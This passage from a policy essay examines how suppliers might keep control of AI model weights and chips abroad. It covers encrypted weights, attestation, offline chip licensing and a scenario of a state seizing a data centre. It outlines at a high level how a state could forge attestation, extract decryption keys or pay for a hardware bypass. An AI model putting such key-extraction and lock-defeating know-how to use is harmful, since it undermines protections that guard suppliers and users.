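| StackWarp (January 2026) | An operator's control of the server's software | Secret keys inside protected AMD systems | AMD issued a fix |

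The stolen attestation keys are the most serious loss for a supplier of models. With one, a state could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. The supplier would check the signature in step 4, find nothing wrong, and send the key for its weights to a machine with no protection. The TEE.fail team also used this kind of forgery against Nvidia's scheme, and showed that an attacker could run AI work without the protection while appearing to have it. The team did not have to break into the AI chip, whose memory is built into the same package and is much harder to tap.

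These teams worked on their own servers, and none took a commercial model from a customer's data centre. A supplier could make an attack harder than it was in their laboratories. But they were university groups with cheap equipment, whereas a state could pay specialists for years and buy as many identical servers as it needed for practice. Software fixes such as AMD's help only if the operator installs them, though a supplier can refuse to send keys to a machine that is out of date.

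The makers' reply about physical attacks is reasonable for the cloud customers they had in mind. AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel said full memory protection would significantly raise customers' costs. Intel's first version of the technology checked more thoroughly for tampering, but it could protect at most a few hundred megabytes, and a large model needs more than a thousand times as much. Makers gave up some of those checks to protect whole servers at a reasonable speed, and a later generation of chips may restore them.

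A supplier can add its own protection by accepting attestation only from chips whose serial numbers it has recorded, and rejecting any chip it knows to be compromised. It can also copy the banks, which keep their most important keys in small sealed modules that erase everything when opened. An AI server is harder to seal this way because it gives off a lot of heat and needs large openings for cooling and cables. The supplier could instead post its own guards at the data centre, but the guards would have to let the local police in.

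### Why one extraction is enough

A state with the encrypted file on its disks needs only the key to recover the model, so it does not have to copy the whole model out of the protected hardware. For a common form of encryption, the key is 32 bytes long. With it, the state can decrypt the file on any computer and save the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an inexpensive portable drive.

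The expiry date no longer applies to that copy, because the supplier's software enforced it and the state now runs the model with its own software. Changing the encryption key would not help the supplier either, since a new key would protect only later versions of the model, just as new Blu-ray keys protected only later discs.

The supplier probably wouldn't know that it had lost control. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and a careful state would keep requesting renewals and paying its bills, much as SlySoft kept its spare player key secret until the key was needed. When the supplier refused a renewal, the state could switch to its copy of the key, and the supplier might believe for months that the revocation had worked.

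Even modest odds of extraction add up. Suppose a determined state has a chance q of getting the key in any one year, and that the chance stays the same. The probability that the weights are still protected after t years is

P(t) = (1 − q)^t

At q = 10%, this probability is 59% after five years. If n states have the same model, and any of them might pass a copy to the others, the probability falls to (1 − q)^(nt). With ten states, it is about 0.5% after five years. The 10% is only an illustration, and the formula treats each state's attempts as independent. In practice, a class break would let several states succeed in quick succession. Giving each country a different key would not help, because the decrypted weights would be identical. The supplier could make tiny changes to each country's weights, which could identify the source of a leak but not prevent it.

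Timing still gives the supplier one advantage, because the recipient must extract the key before the last loan of it runs out. After that, the protected software has erased the key, and the supplier will not send another, however convincing the forged attestation. A government that trusted its supplier and never prepared would be left with a terabyte of data it could not decrypt. Encryption could therefore work well against a recipient that does not expect a cut-off, or one with nobody able to attack the hardware.

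## Chips that need a licence to keep running

Encrypting the weights protects one supplier's model, but a recipient that loses the model still has the chips and could be running an open-weight model on them within days. Under offline licensing, each chip would need a new licence every few weeks or months, and without one it would shut down or run very slowly. No maker is known to sell an AI chip that works this way. Researchers have published several designs since 2024, and in November 2026 an American congressman said he would introduce a bill to require something similar.

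### How the licence works

A licence here is a small computer file that the chip reads. It is separate from the export licence that a government gives the seller. The scheme has three main parts, according to O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*: the licence, a meter and a throttle. With the details they take from a 2024 design by James Petrie, one of their co-authors, it works roughly like this:

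1. At the factory, the maker fixes two things in a part of the chip that nobody can later rewrite. One is a device number, unique to that chip. The other is the public key of whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer makes a licence for one device number. It contains a serial number and a limit, which is either an expiry date or an amount of computing. The issuer signs it with a private key that never leaves its own premises.
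3. The data centre's staff load the licence into the chip. They can carry it in on a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection.
4. A security module, a small protected circuit, checks the signature with the public key. It also checks the device number, and it rejects any licence with a serial number it has already seen or passed.
5. While the chip runs, the meter counts down what remains.
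6. When nothing remains, the throttle slows or stops the chip until someone loads a new licence.

The signature stops the operator from writing its own licences, the serial number stops it from using a licence twice, and the device number stops it from copying a licence to other chips.

Unlike a DVD player, a licensed chip needs no secret key to check a licence. It contains only a public key, which anyone may read because it can't be used to make licences. An attacker without the issuer's private key therefore has to alter the chip, for instance by replacing the public key, freezing the meter or disabling the throttle. That is generally harder than reading a secret key from memory. But if someone stole the issuer's private key and published it, anyone could make licences for every chip that uses the matching public key, and the scheme would no longer work for those chips.

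An expiry date has the same clock problem as a key on loan. Petrie favours counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, but this weakens revocation. A state could stretch a 90-day allowance to 900 days by running its chips a tenth of the time, or switch them off and save the allowance for a war.

### The published designs

The earliest detailed proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current licence. Operators would have to install security updates to keep their chips running, so a chipmaker could fix newly discovered flaws in the mechanism. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia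 already had many of the necessary features. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the rest, mostly to protect the module against tampering.

RAND, another American research organisation, published a design the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 such mechanisms, reports that RAND's chips would fall to 1% of their normal performance when a licence ran out. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra features on server processors. The design could reuse the counters that already track operations and data transfers on Nvidia's H100. Ansari considers reused counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built them for debugging and operators can reach them through the firmware.

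Petrie's design spreads the lock across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry and check the licence separately, so an attacker cannot defeat the lock by removing one module. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

| Design | What happens without a licence | Readiness | Protection against tampering |
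|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | The security module blocks the chip | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms | Tamper-evident first, tamper-proof in later generations |
| RAND | The chip falls to 1% of its performance | Builds partly on counters in existing chips | Weak if operators can reach the counters |
| O'Gara and colleagues | The chip stops or runs at reduced capacity | Early research; major chip changes could take several years | Undecided; they list casings, sensors and self-destruction to test |

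Ansari puts hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Other researchers in that survey estimate that licensed chips would take four years to become widespread after the first ones arrived. If chipmakers began in 2027, the first licensed chips would arrive between 2028 and 2031 and become common between 2032 and 2035. Chips already delivered would stay unlicensed unless their owners accepted new firmware. CNAS suggests using firmware for an early version of the licence, but a government worried about a cut-off would have good reason to refuse the update.

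The protection a chip needs depends on who has it. O'Gara and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing attackers into those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to hide the attack, and those who spend a lot and do not care who notices. A recipient state that has openly seized a data centre is in the third group. Tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a mark, would not deter it, because the supplier's inspectors could no longer get in to check them. Seized chips would therefore need protection that works without inspections. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for an arms-control treaty, where inspectors keep visiting and cheating has consequences.

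O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would disable or destroy themselves if someone broke into the casing. A mesh of fine wires or a radio signal inside the casing could detect the break-in. The chip could then erase the key it needs to start, blow its own fuses, or ignite a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. These ideas come mostly from small devices that produce little heat, such as bank cards, and AI chips are hard to seal because they run hot. The sensors also need power while the chip is switched off or in transit. Even a low rate of false alarms would be expensive in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

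### Location reporting does not stop anything

Chip tracking only shows where a chip is, though politicians often discuss it together with chip licensing. In the usual method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Timings from several servers can narrow down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

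An operator can delay the chip's responses, but a regulator can treat unexplained delays as a warning sign. A more serious attack is to extract the chip's private key and put it in another device, in a location that would not raise suspicion, which then responds in the chip's place.

Location tracking helps against smugglers but not against a government that takes over a data centre, because the chips have not moved and their location reports would still be correct. A maker could combine tracking with licensing, so that a chip would stop running unless it was confirmed to be in an approved country, but chips in the seized data centre would still pass that check.

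### How long the chips would keep running

Suppose an operator has N chips on licences that last T days, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. When the issuer stops renewing, the average chip has half its term left, so the fleet can still do

N × T / 2

chip-days of work. For 100,000 chips on 90-day licences, that is 4.5 million chip-days. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours, or 1.3 million chip-days, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model on H100s. The leftover licences would in principle cover more than three such training runs, though the number of working chips would shrink every day. More than half of the 4.5 million falls in the first month.

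Staggering the expiry dates limits how much computing a state can gain by timing a seizure. If all 100,000 licences expired together, the licensed computing left at the time of a seizure could be anything from zero to 9 million chip-days, and a state planning one would act the day after a renewal.

As with keys on loan, a shorter licence term leaves a chip less time to run after the issuer stops renewing its licence, but it exposes honest customers to failures of the issuer's servers. If the issuer cannot renew licences for three days, every chip whose licence expires in that time stops.

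| Licence term | Chip-days left after renewal stops | Chips that a three-day failure would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.25 million | about 800 |
| 90 days | 4.5 million | about 3,300 |
| 30 days | 1.5 million | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 350,000 | about 43,000 |
| 1 day | 50,000 | all 100,000 |

Customers could protect themselves by renewing early. If an operator replaces each 90-day licence when 45 days remain, a failure of up to 45 days won't stop any of its chips. But every chip then always has between 45 and 90 days left, and the leftover rises to 6.75 million chip-days. With seven-day licences renewed halfway through, the leftover would be 525,000 chip-days, but the chips could only keep running through a failure of up to three and a half days. That might suit a large cloud company with engineers on duty all night, but not an isolated site.

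### When breaking the lock pays

A state with locked chips can try to bypass the lock. Let F be the cost of finding a method that works, which the state pays once, and c the cost of applying it to each chip. If an unlocked chip is worth v, unlocking N chips brings a gain of N(v − c) − F. The state comes out ahead if

N > F / (v − c)

Suppose the method costs $50 million to find and $500 per chip to apply, and a working chip is worth $20,000. The state then gains if it has more than about 2,560 chips, and a single large data centre has many times that number.

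| Cost of finding a bypass (F) | Cost per chip (c) | Chips needed to make it pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500 | about 2,560 |
| $500 million | $500 | about 25,600 |
| $50 million | $10,000 | 5,000 |
| $50 million | $19,000 | 50,000 |
| $500 million | $19,000 | 500,000 |
| Any amount | $20,000 or more | It never pays |

To deter a state with 100,000 chips by raising F alone, designers would have to make the bypass cost more than $1.95 billion to find. They can't count on that, because university teams have defeated related protections on server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, and one lucky discovery can make F small. The first state to find a class break could also sell it to others for a fraction of what it paid.

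The cost per chip, c, is harder to avoid because the state has to pay it again for every chip. If the bypass is software, c is close to zero. If technicians have to open each chip's casing, remove its coating and rework circuits a few millionths of a millimetre across, c could approach the value of the chip. Petrie's thousands of separate blocks would raise c, and so would a casing that destroys the chip when opened. If each attempt costs $500 and ruins the chip half the time, the average gain per attempt falls from $19,500 to $9,500, and the state needs about 5,260 chips to break even. If 95% of attempts ruin the chip, the state needs 100,000.

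The value v can differ from the market price. A state under export controls may be unable to buy more chips at any price, so a working one might be worth $60,000 to it. That would lower the first row's figure from 2,560 chips to about 840. If a bypass takes two years to find, v falls because the chips are two years older. An army that badly wanted one particular system might pay for a bypass even at a loss.

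### A seized data centre, day by day

No government is known to have seized a large foreign-owned AI data centre. Suppose one seizes a centre with 100,000 chips. Police enter in the morning, and the owner's staff abroad see the alarms.

On day 1 the owner closes its remote accounts, and its overseas customers lose service. If it acts before the police unplug the cables, it can also erase its models or stop providing the keys to encrypted ones. The chips keep running whether or not they need licences. The state has the building, the electricity and probably most of the engineers. They may need days or weeks to reinstall the software before they can load an open-weight model.

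Without licensing, most of the chips would keep working. At the rate of faults in Meta's training run, about 97,700 would still work on day 90 and about 82,800 after two years. The state would lose the owner's updates and support, but it would have a large computing centre for as long as it could keep it cooled.

If a supplier stops renewing staggered 90-day licences on 100,000 chips, about 1,100 licences expire each day. Half have expired by day 45 and all by day 90. In the RAND design, a chip without a licence would still run at 1% of its normal speed. Together the 100,000 chips would do as much work as 1,000 normal ones, which is far too little to train a leading model but might be enough to run a smaller one for a few ministries. To prevent that use too, the supplier would need a throttle that cut the speed to zero.

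| | No licences | 90-day licences, and the lock holds | 90-day licences, and engineers break the lock after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | All the chips work; hosted services stop | The same | The same |
| Day 90 | About 97,700 chips | None, or the equivalent of about 1,000 | None, or the equivalent of about 1,000 |
| Year 2 | About 82,800 chips | None, or the equivalent of about 800 | About 80,000, minus any that the bypass destroys |

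The state in this example has about 40 times as many chips as it needs to make the $50 million bypass worth the money, so it would certainly try. If it succeeded after a year, it would have lost about nine months' use of the chips because of the licences. That could matter a great deal in a war, but it would matter much less to a government that planned to use the centre for a decade.

A quiet takeover would be harder to deal with, because the licence identifies the chip and not the person using it. A government could leave the foreign company nominally in charge and order its local managers to give the security services half the machines and keep requesting licences as usual. The issuer would keep renewing them until somebody told it what was happening.

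### The locks on American nuclear bombs

The United States has long kept nuclear bombs at bases in allied countries. Most estimates put about 100 of them in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Around 1960, members of Congress who toured these bases were alarmed to find allied jets ready for take-off with American bombs attached and little more than a young American sentry to stop an unauthorised flight. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

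The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a code. On later models, too many wrong guesses disable the weapon. Designers buried the lock deep inside so that nobody can bypass it without taking much of the weapon apart. American crews can also give a command that wrecks the weapon's internal parts without setting it off.

As well as locking the bombs, the United States keeps them in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, guarded by American troops. In July 2016, after a failed coup in Turkey, Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik air base, where the United States keeps some of the bombs, for about a week and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The Americans ran the base on generators and kept custody of the bombs. If Turkish troops had tried to take them, the locks would have had to hold only until American forces could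 recover or destroy the bombs.

A chip in a seized data centre has no guards and nobody coming to recover it, so its lock has to hold for the rest of the chip's useful life. The nearest nuclear parallel is Ukraine, which inherited about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads in 1991 while Moscow kept the launch codes. Some Western analysts thought Ukraine could have gained full control of the missiles in 12 to 18 months. It never seriously tried, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. The locks may have done little more than give Washington and Moscow time to negotiate.

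### Nvidia, Beijing and the H20

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has publicly rejected any disabling function. Its position hardened during a dispute over the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with American export rules on China. The American government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. It pointed out that American legislators wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature.

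Nvidia denied that the H20 had any such function, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that it did. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia still lost business over the suspicion. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly told some suppliers to stop work on it. The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers.

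The legislators' bill was the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Its main purpose is to catch smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". Software, firmware, hardware or regular audits of the building that holds the chips would all count. Companies would have to report to BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering.

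A chip could meet these requirements without being able to shut itself down. The bill as introduced told the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work, which could include disabling them. The March text gives the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them if it chooses, so, as Rehman notes, they might not become compulsory for about four years. The first requirement also has little bearing on a seized data centre, because chips that stay in an approved country have not gone to a destination of concern.

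In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's engineers had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to offline licensing than anything in the Chip Security Act.

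Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that lets customers monitor their chips and show where they are, and repeated that its chips had no kill switches. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool's records support audits by BIS, and that the announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress about reports that advanced chips had reached China. The tool identifies and locates chips, but Nvidia did not announce any means of stopping them.

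Congress may soon add a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the move on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it, and the text was due within days, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another of the bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

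As of early December 2026, Nvidia data-centre chips have several of the parts a licensing scheme would need. The H100, for example, has a secret key fused into it at the factory, a check that its firmware is genuine, a way to sign statements about itself, and counters for the work it does, but it has no licence that expires.

### Would the lock be a gift to hackers?

Reber called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that any function that can stop a chip is a flaw, because whoever gains control of it can stop hospitals, banks and power companies along with the intended target. He mentioned the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let the American government decrypt phone calls. A researcher found a serious weakness in it in 1994, and the project failed.

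The objection is strongest against a remote command. If one signed message can stop any chip, a thief with the signing key can quickly stop all of them. Offline licensing has no such message, so a thief who stole the licence-signing key could keep chips running that the issuer wanted to stop, but could not make a licence expire early. CNAS also stresses that its scheme needs no secret monitoring and no hidden way into the chip. Customers would know about the licence before they bought the chip.

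An attacker could still block renewals, perhaps by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic. An operator that renewed its 90-day licences halfway through would have at least 45 days before any chip stopped working, which is probably long enough to deliver new licences another way. The customers with one-day licences would lose the use of their chips within a day. A faulty security module would be worse, because the same mistake in every chip could shut down computers at hospitals that had done nothing wrong, and a maker might need weeks to test and distribute a fix.

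None of this protects a customer from an issuer that decides to withhold licences, or from a government that orders it to. Some researchers would therefore divide the power to issue them. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a group of governments would share that power, and certain decisions would need the agreement of a majority or of every member. This would reassure a country that feared Washington acting alone. It could also slow or block a revocation, since the recipient might need only a few allies in the group to keep receiving licences.

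## Whether the threat is credible, and what it costs to hold

A lock on a chip or a model can work perfectly and still not influence a recipient that expects the supplier never to use it. Cutting off a customer costs a supplier money and alarms its other customers, so a government tempted to break its agreement may reasonably bet that the supplier won't do it. Friendly governments worry instead that the supplier might cut them off when they have done nothing wrong.

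### Why a threat needs a commitment

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied threats that the threatener would rather not carry out. A union that strikes for weeks over a few cents an hour may lose more than it could win. But if the employer believes the threat and gives way, the union gets the raise without striking. To convince the employer, the union has to make sure beforehand that it would have a reason to strike if the employer refused. It might stake its reputation on striking, or hand the decision to somebody who would not bear the losses.

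Schelling also mentioned lorries with signs stating that the driver could not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening such a driver. Offline licensing would protect a supplier's local staff in the same way, because the key that signs licences stays with the issuer abroad. An expiring licence also helps a hesitant supplier, because the service ends if officials do nothing. But the supplier can always sign another licence, so the recipient can keep pressing for one.

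The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why a host government's bargaining position tends to improve. A mining company can demand good terms while it is still deciding whether to come. Once it has paid for a mine that it can't move, and local people have learned to run it, the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and it fits a foreign-owned data centre well. With hosted access, however, the customer makes the investment that is hard to move, such as software and working habits built around one model, so the customer's bargaining position weakens over time.

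In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson distinguished threats, which rivals make, from commitments that protect a relationship both sides want to keep. One such commitment is a hostage, something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks the deal. A hostage works best if the party holding it has little use for it, and so little reason to seize it. A data centre full of AI chips is therefore a bad hostage for a supplier to leave in a recipient state. A deposit in a neutral country's bank, payable only after an arbitrator's ruling, would be safer.

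Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that much of the world's finance and internet traffic passes through a few network hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others or shut them out. In 2012, for example, EU sanctions forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries banks' payment messages, to disconnect Iranian banks. American cloud and AI companies are also such hubs. But countries that see a hub used against others have reason to look for a way around it.

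### When a threat deters

Suppose a recipient state is thinking of doing something its supplier forbids, such as handing its chips to the secret police. Let G be what it would gain, L what it would lose in a cut-off, and q the chance that the supplier carries out the threat and the cut-off works. The threat deters the recipient if

q × L > G

If L is 100 and G is 30, in the same units, q must exceed 0.3. q is the chance that the supplier acts multiplied by the chance that the mechanism then works. If the supplier would act only half the time, the mechanism must work more than 60% of the time.

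| Chance that the supplier acts | How often the mechanism must work |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 30% of the time |
| 75% | more than 40% |
| 50% | more than 60% |
| 40% | more than 75% |
| 30% or less | no mechanism is good enough |

In the 50% row, a lock that works 90% of the time would raise q to 0.45. The supplier could also reach 0.45 with the old lock by convincing the recipient that it would act 75% of the time.

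The recipient can weaken the threat by reducing L. If switching to an open-weight model would preserve 60% of the value the recipient got from the foreign one, L falls to 40 and q must exceed 0.75. A supplier that would act only half the time then cannot deter the recipient, even with a perfect lock. Schelling thought the target's best defence was to do the forbidden thing before anyone made the threat, as a state does when it quietly extracts a model's key while relations are still good.

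The rule also assumes that a recipient that behaves well will keep its service. Suppose it has a chance p of losing the service anyway, perhaps through a political quarrel over something else. Compliance then costs it p × L on average, and the threat deters only if

(q − p) × L > G

If p is 0.1, q must exceed 0.4, so a supplier that would act half the time needs a mechanism that works more than 80% of the time. If p is 0.2, even a perfect mechanism would not be enough for that supplier. Unpredictable suppliers deter less because their customers gain less from good behaviour.

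Russia is an extreme case. When it banned aircraft exports in March 2022, sanctions had already cut off parts and required the lessors to end their leases. Returning the jets would not have restored the parts supply or the leases, so Russia had little left to lose by keeping them.

These numbers are only illustrations, and no government can measure L precisely. Leaders also defy threats out of pride, or because their voters would punish them for giving in.

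### What acting costs the supplier

The supplier has a calculation of its own. It gains from acting if

w × B + R > S + T

Here B is the benefit of stopping the recipient, w is the chance that the mechanism works, and R is the value of showing others that the supplier carries out its threats. S stands for lost sales to the recipient, and T stands for sales lost because other customers no longer trust the supplier.

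Lost business from other foreign customers can easily be the largest cost of a cut-off. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services a year to the recipient and $40 billion to other foreign customers. If the cut-off leads those customers to move 5% of their business to rivals, the company loses $2 billion a year, twice what it loses from the recipient. The loss would probably be smaller if those customers thought the recipient deserved to be cut off.

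William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls deprive American companies of revenue they need to develop their next products and encourage foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. He says this has happened before with technologies including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. But he also thinks loose controls let technology reach hostile states, and he sees neither approach as clearly better.

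When a government orders the cut-off, it gets most of the benefit, while the company bears most of the lost sales. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic had to disable its best models. This arrangement resembles Schelling's idea of handing a threat to someone who does not bear the cost of carrying it out. It makes a threat from Washington easier to believe than one from a company that needs the customer's money.

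### The G7 after the June order

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of the most advanced models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI.

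Macron also appealed to American commercial interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be switched off at any moment (Stargardter, Reuters, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He was warning Washington about T in the supplier's calculation.

In the speech published by PMIndia, Narendra Modi, whose country was a guest at the summit, argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that democracies should therefore have access to advanced models to protect their critical systems. He did not mention the order. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also wanted the technology available to every country, though he added that Europe needed to catch up. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*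 (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify".

These leaders wanted more access to American models now, although they also wanted to depend on them less in future. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the most advanced models for cyber defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that their AI lunch with the companies' chiefs produced no binding outcomes. In his closing statement, Macron said ministers would meet in September to complete plans for cooperation among democracies on such models (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026).

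### Was June a switch aimed at Europe?

Many European politicians thought the threat was credible. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who has fought transatlantic data transfers in court, called the order a clear case of a kill switch. Jordan Bardella, on the French right, used it to urge support for the French AI company Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

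The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects these reactions and argues that they misread what happened. The American government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seemed satisfied when Anthropic did so, which suggests that it wasn't singling out Europe.

He thinks the order mentioned only foreigners because export control was the strongest legal tool quickly available. American emergency-powers law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to restricting domestic use of an American product. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting companies to make things, and the government has no power to recall a model as it might recall a dangerous medicine. On this reading, the June order was a security measure, possibly a badly judged one, and it applied to foreigners because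 of the limits of the available law.

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, concludes that Washington has shown it can use AI access as foreign policy leverage, acting alone and with immediate effect worldwide. Rostoum also thinks the order backfired because it took a useful tool from people who repair software and did not affect Chinese models.

Christakis has the better evidence about the motive. But he too accepts that one government's decision took the models away from everyone at short notice. That probably matters more than the motive to a country deciding whether to depend on the models. An order against a customer that had broken its terms would have raised q for anyone thinking of doing the same, but the June order hit customers who had complied, so it raised p. If other governments see it that way, the order made future American threats slightly less effective, whatever officials intended.

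### Building and downloading alternatives

Governments had started looking for alternatives well before June. Chavez counted about 40 government-backed AI projects in roughly 30 countries in late 2024. In January 2026 he counted more than three times as many projects. Governments back them partly because they fear a cut-off, but also to keep data under their own laws, support local companies and preserve national languages.

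The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in early June, also before the order. As Chavez describes it, the Act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires control of the full supply chain, free from interference by non-EU countries. Public agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace foreign services with European ones.

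Chavez doubts that this would remove America's ability to switch the models off, because a European-owned data centre would still depend on American technology. He warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return. His objection is strongest for systems that depend on American servers every day. Earlier cases suggest that losing American updates would hurt a European operator slowly if it already had the chips and a copy of the model.

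Switching to open-weight models is a quicker way for customers to escape a supplier's control. Many countries see these models as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Chinese ones are often cheaper than closed American models. CNAS wants Washington to offer these customers American open-weight models as well, after testing them for dangerous abilities. This would keep customers using American technology, but the supplier would be unable to shut off the copies it gave them.

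Chinese models also create dependence. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that relying on China's AI industry would probably leave Europe worse off than relying on America's. That seems right for Chinese cloud services but less convincing for a downloaded model, which keeps working whatever Beijing does. The risk with downloaded models is that later versions may not be released openly, and CNAS has reported that draft Chinese export controls may signal a retreat from open weights.

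A government that keeps all its data and computing on its own soil to avoid an American cut-off could also lose it all in a war or a fire. CNAS gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, where Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, and banking and payment services failed. Amazon offers backup in other countries, but Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited its use.

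### Europe's F-35s

European governments had already had a similar argument about fighter aircraft. After the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, politicians in countries that had bought the American F-35 began asking whether the United States could disable it. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the jet and could imagine the United States threatening to disable Danish weapons to get Greenland.

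The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the jet had no kill switch, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of one. But foreign operators rely on the United States for spare parts, software and maintenance systems. They also need mission data files, which help the jet recognise enemy radars and missiles. Specialists in Florida prepare most of these files. An F-35 without new files could still take off, but flying it against modern air defences would become more dangerous.

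In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. He gave no details, and altering the software would not supply spare parts. An American refusal to supply them would therefore work mostly like the sanctions on Russian airlines, except that an air force at war may not have years to adapt.

The worry had some effect on sales. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when asked about replacing the country's F-16s with F-35s, and Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s. Yet in October 2025 Denmark announced it would buy 16 more, despite President Trump's demands for Greenland. No European fighter has the F-35's combination of stealth and sensors, and an air force that already has the jet saves money by buying the same type.

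AI customers can leave more easily than fighter buyers, because a new fighter takes years to buy and its pilots need new training. Chicago Policy Review says that a fighter is largely fixed once delivered, while a hosted model can change at any time. That understates how much an F-35 depends on America, but a hosted model can indeed disappear much faster. Suppliers of hosted models can therefore cut off a customer faster than an aircraft maker can, but they probably also lose worried customers faster.

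### Promises not to cut off allies

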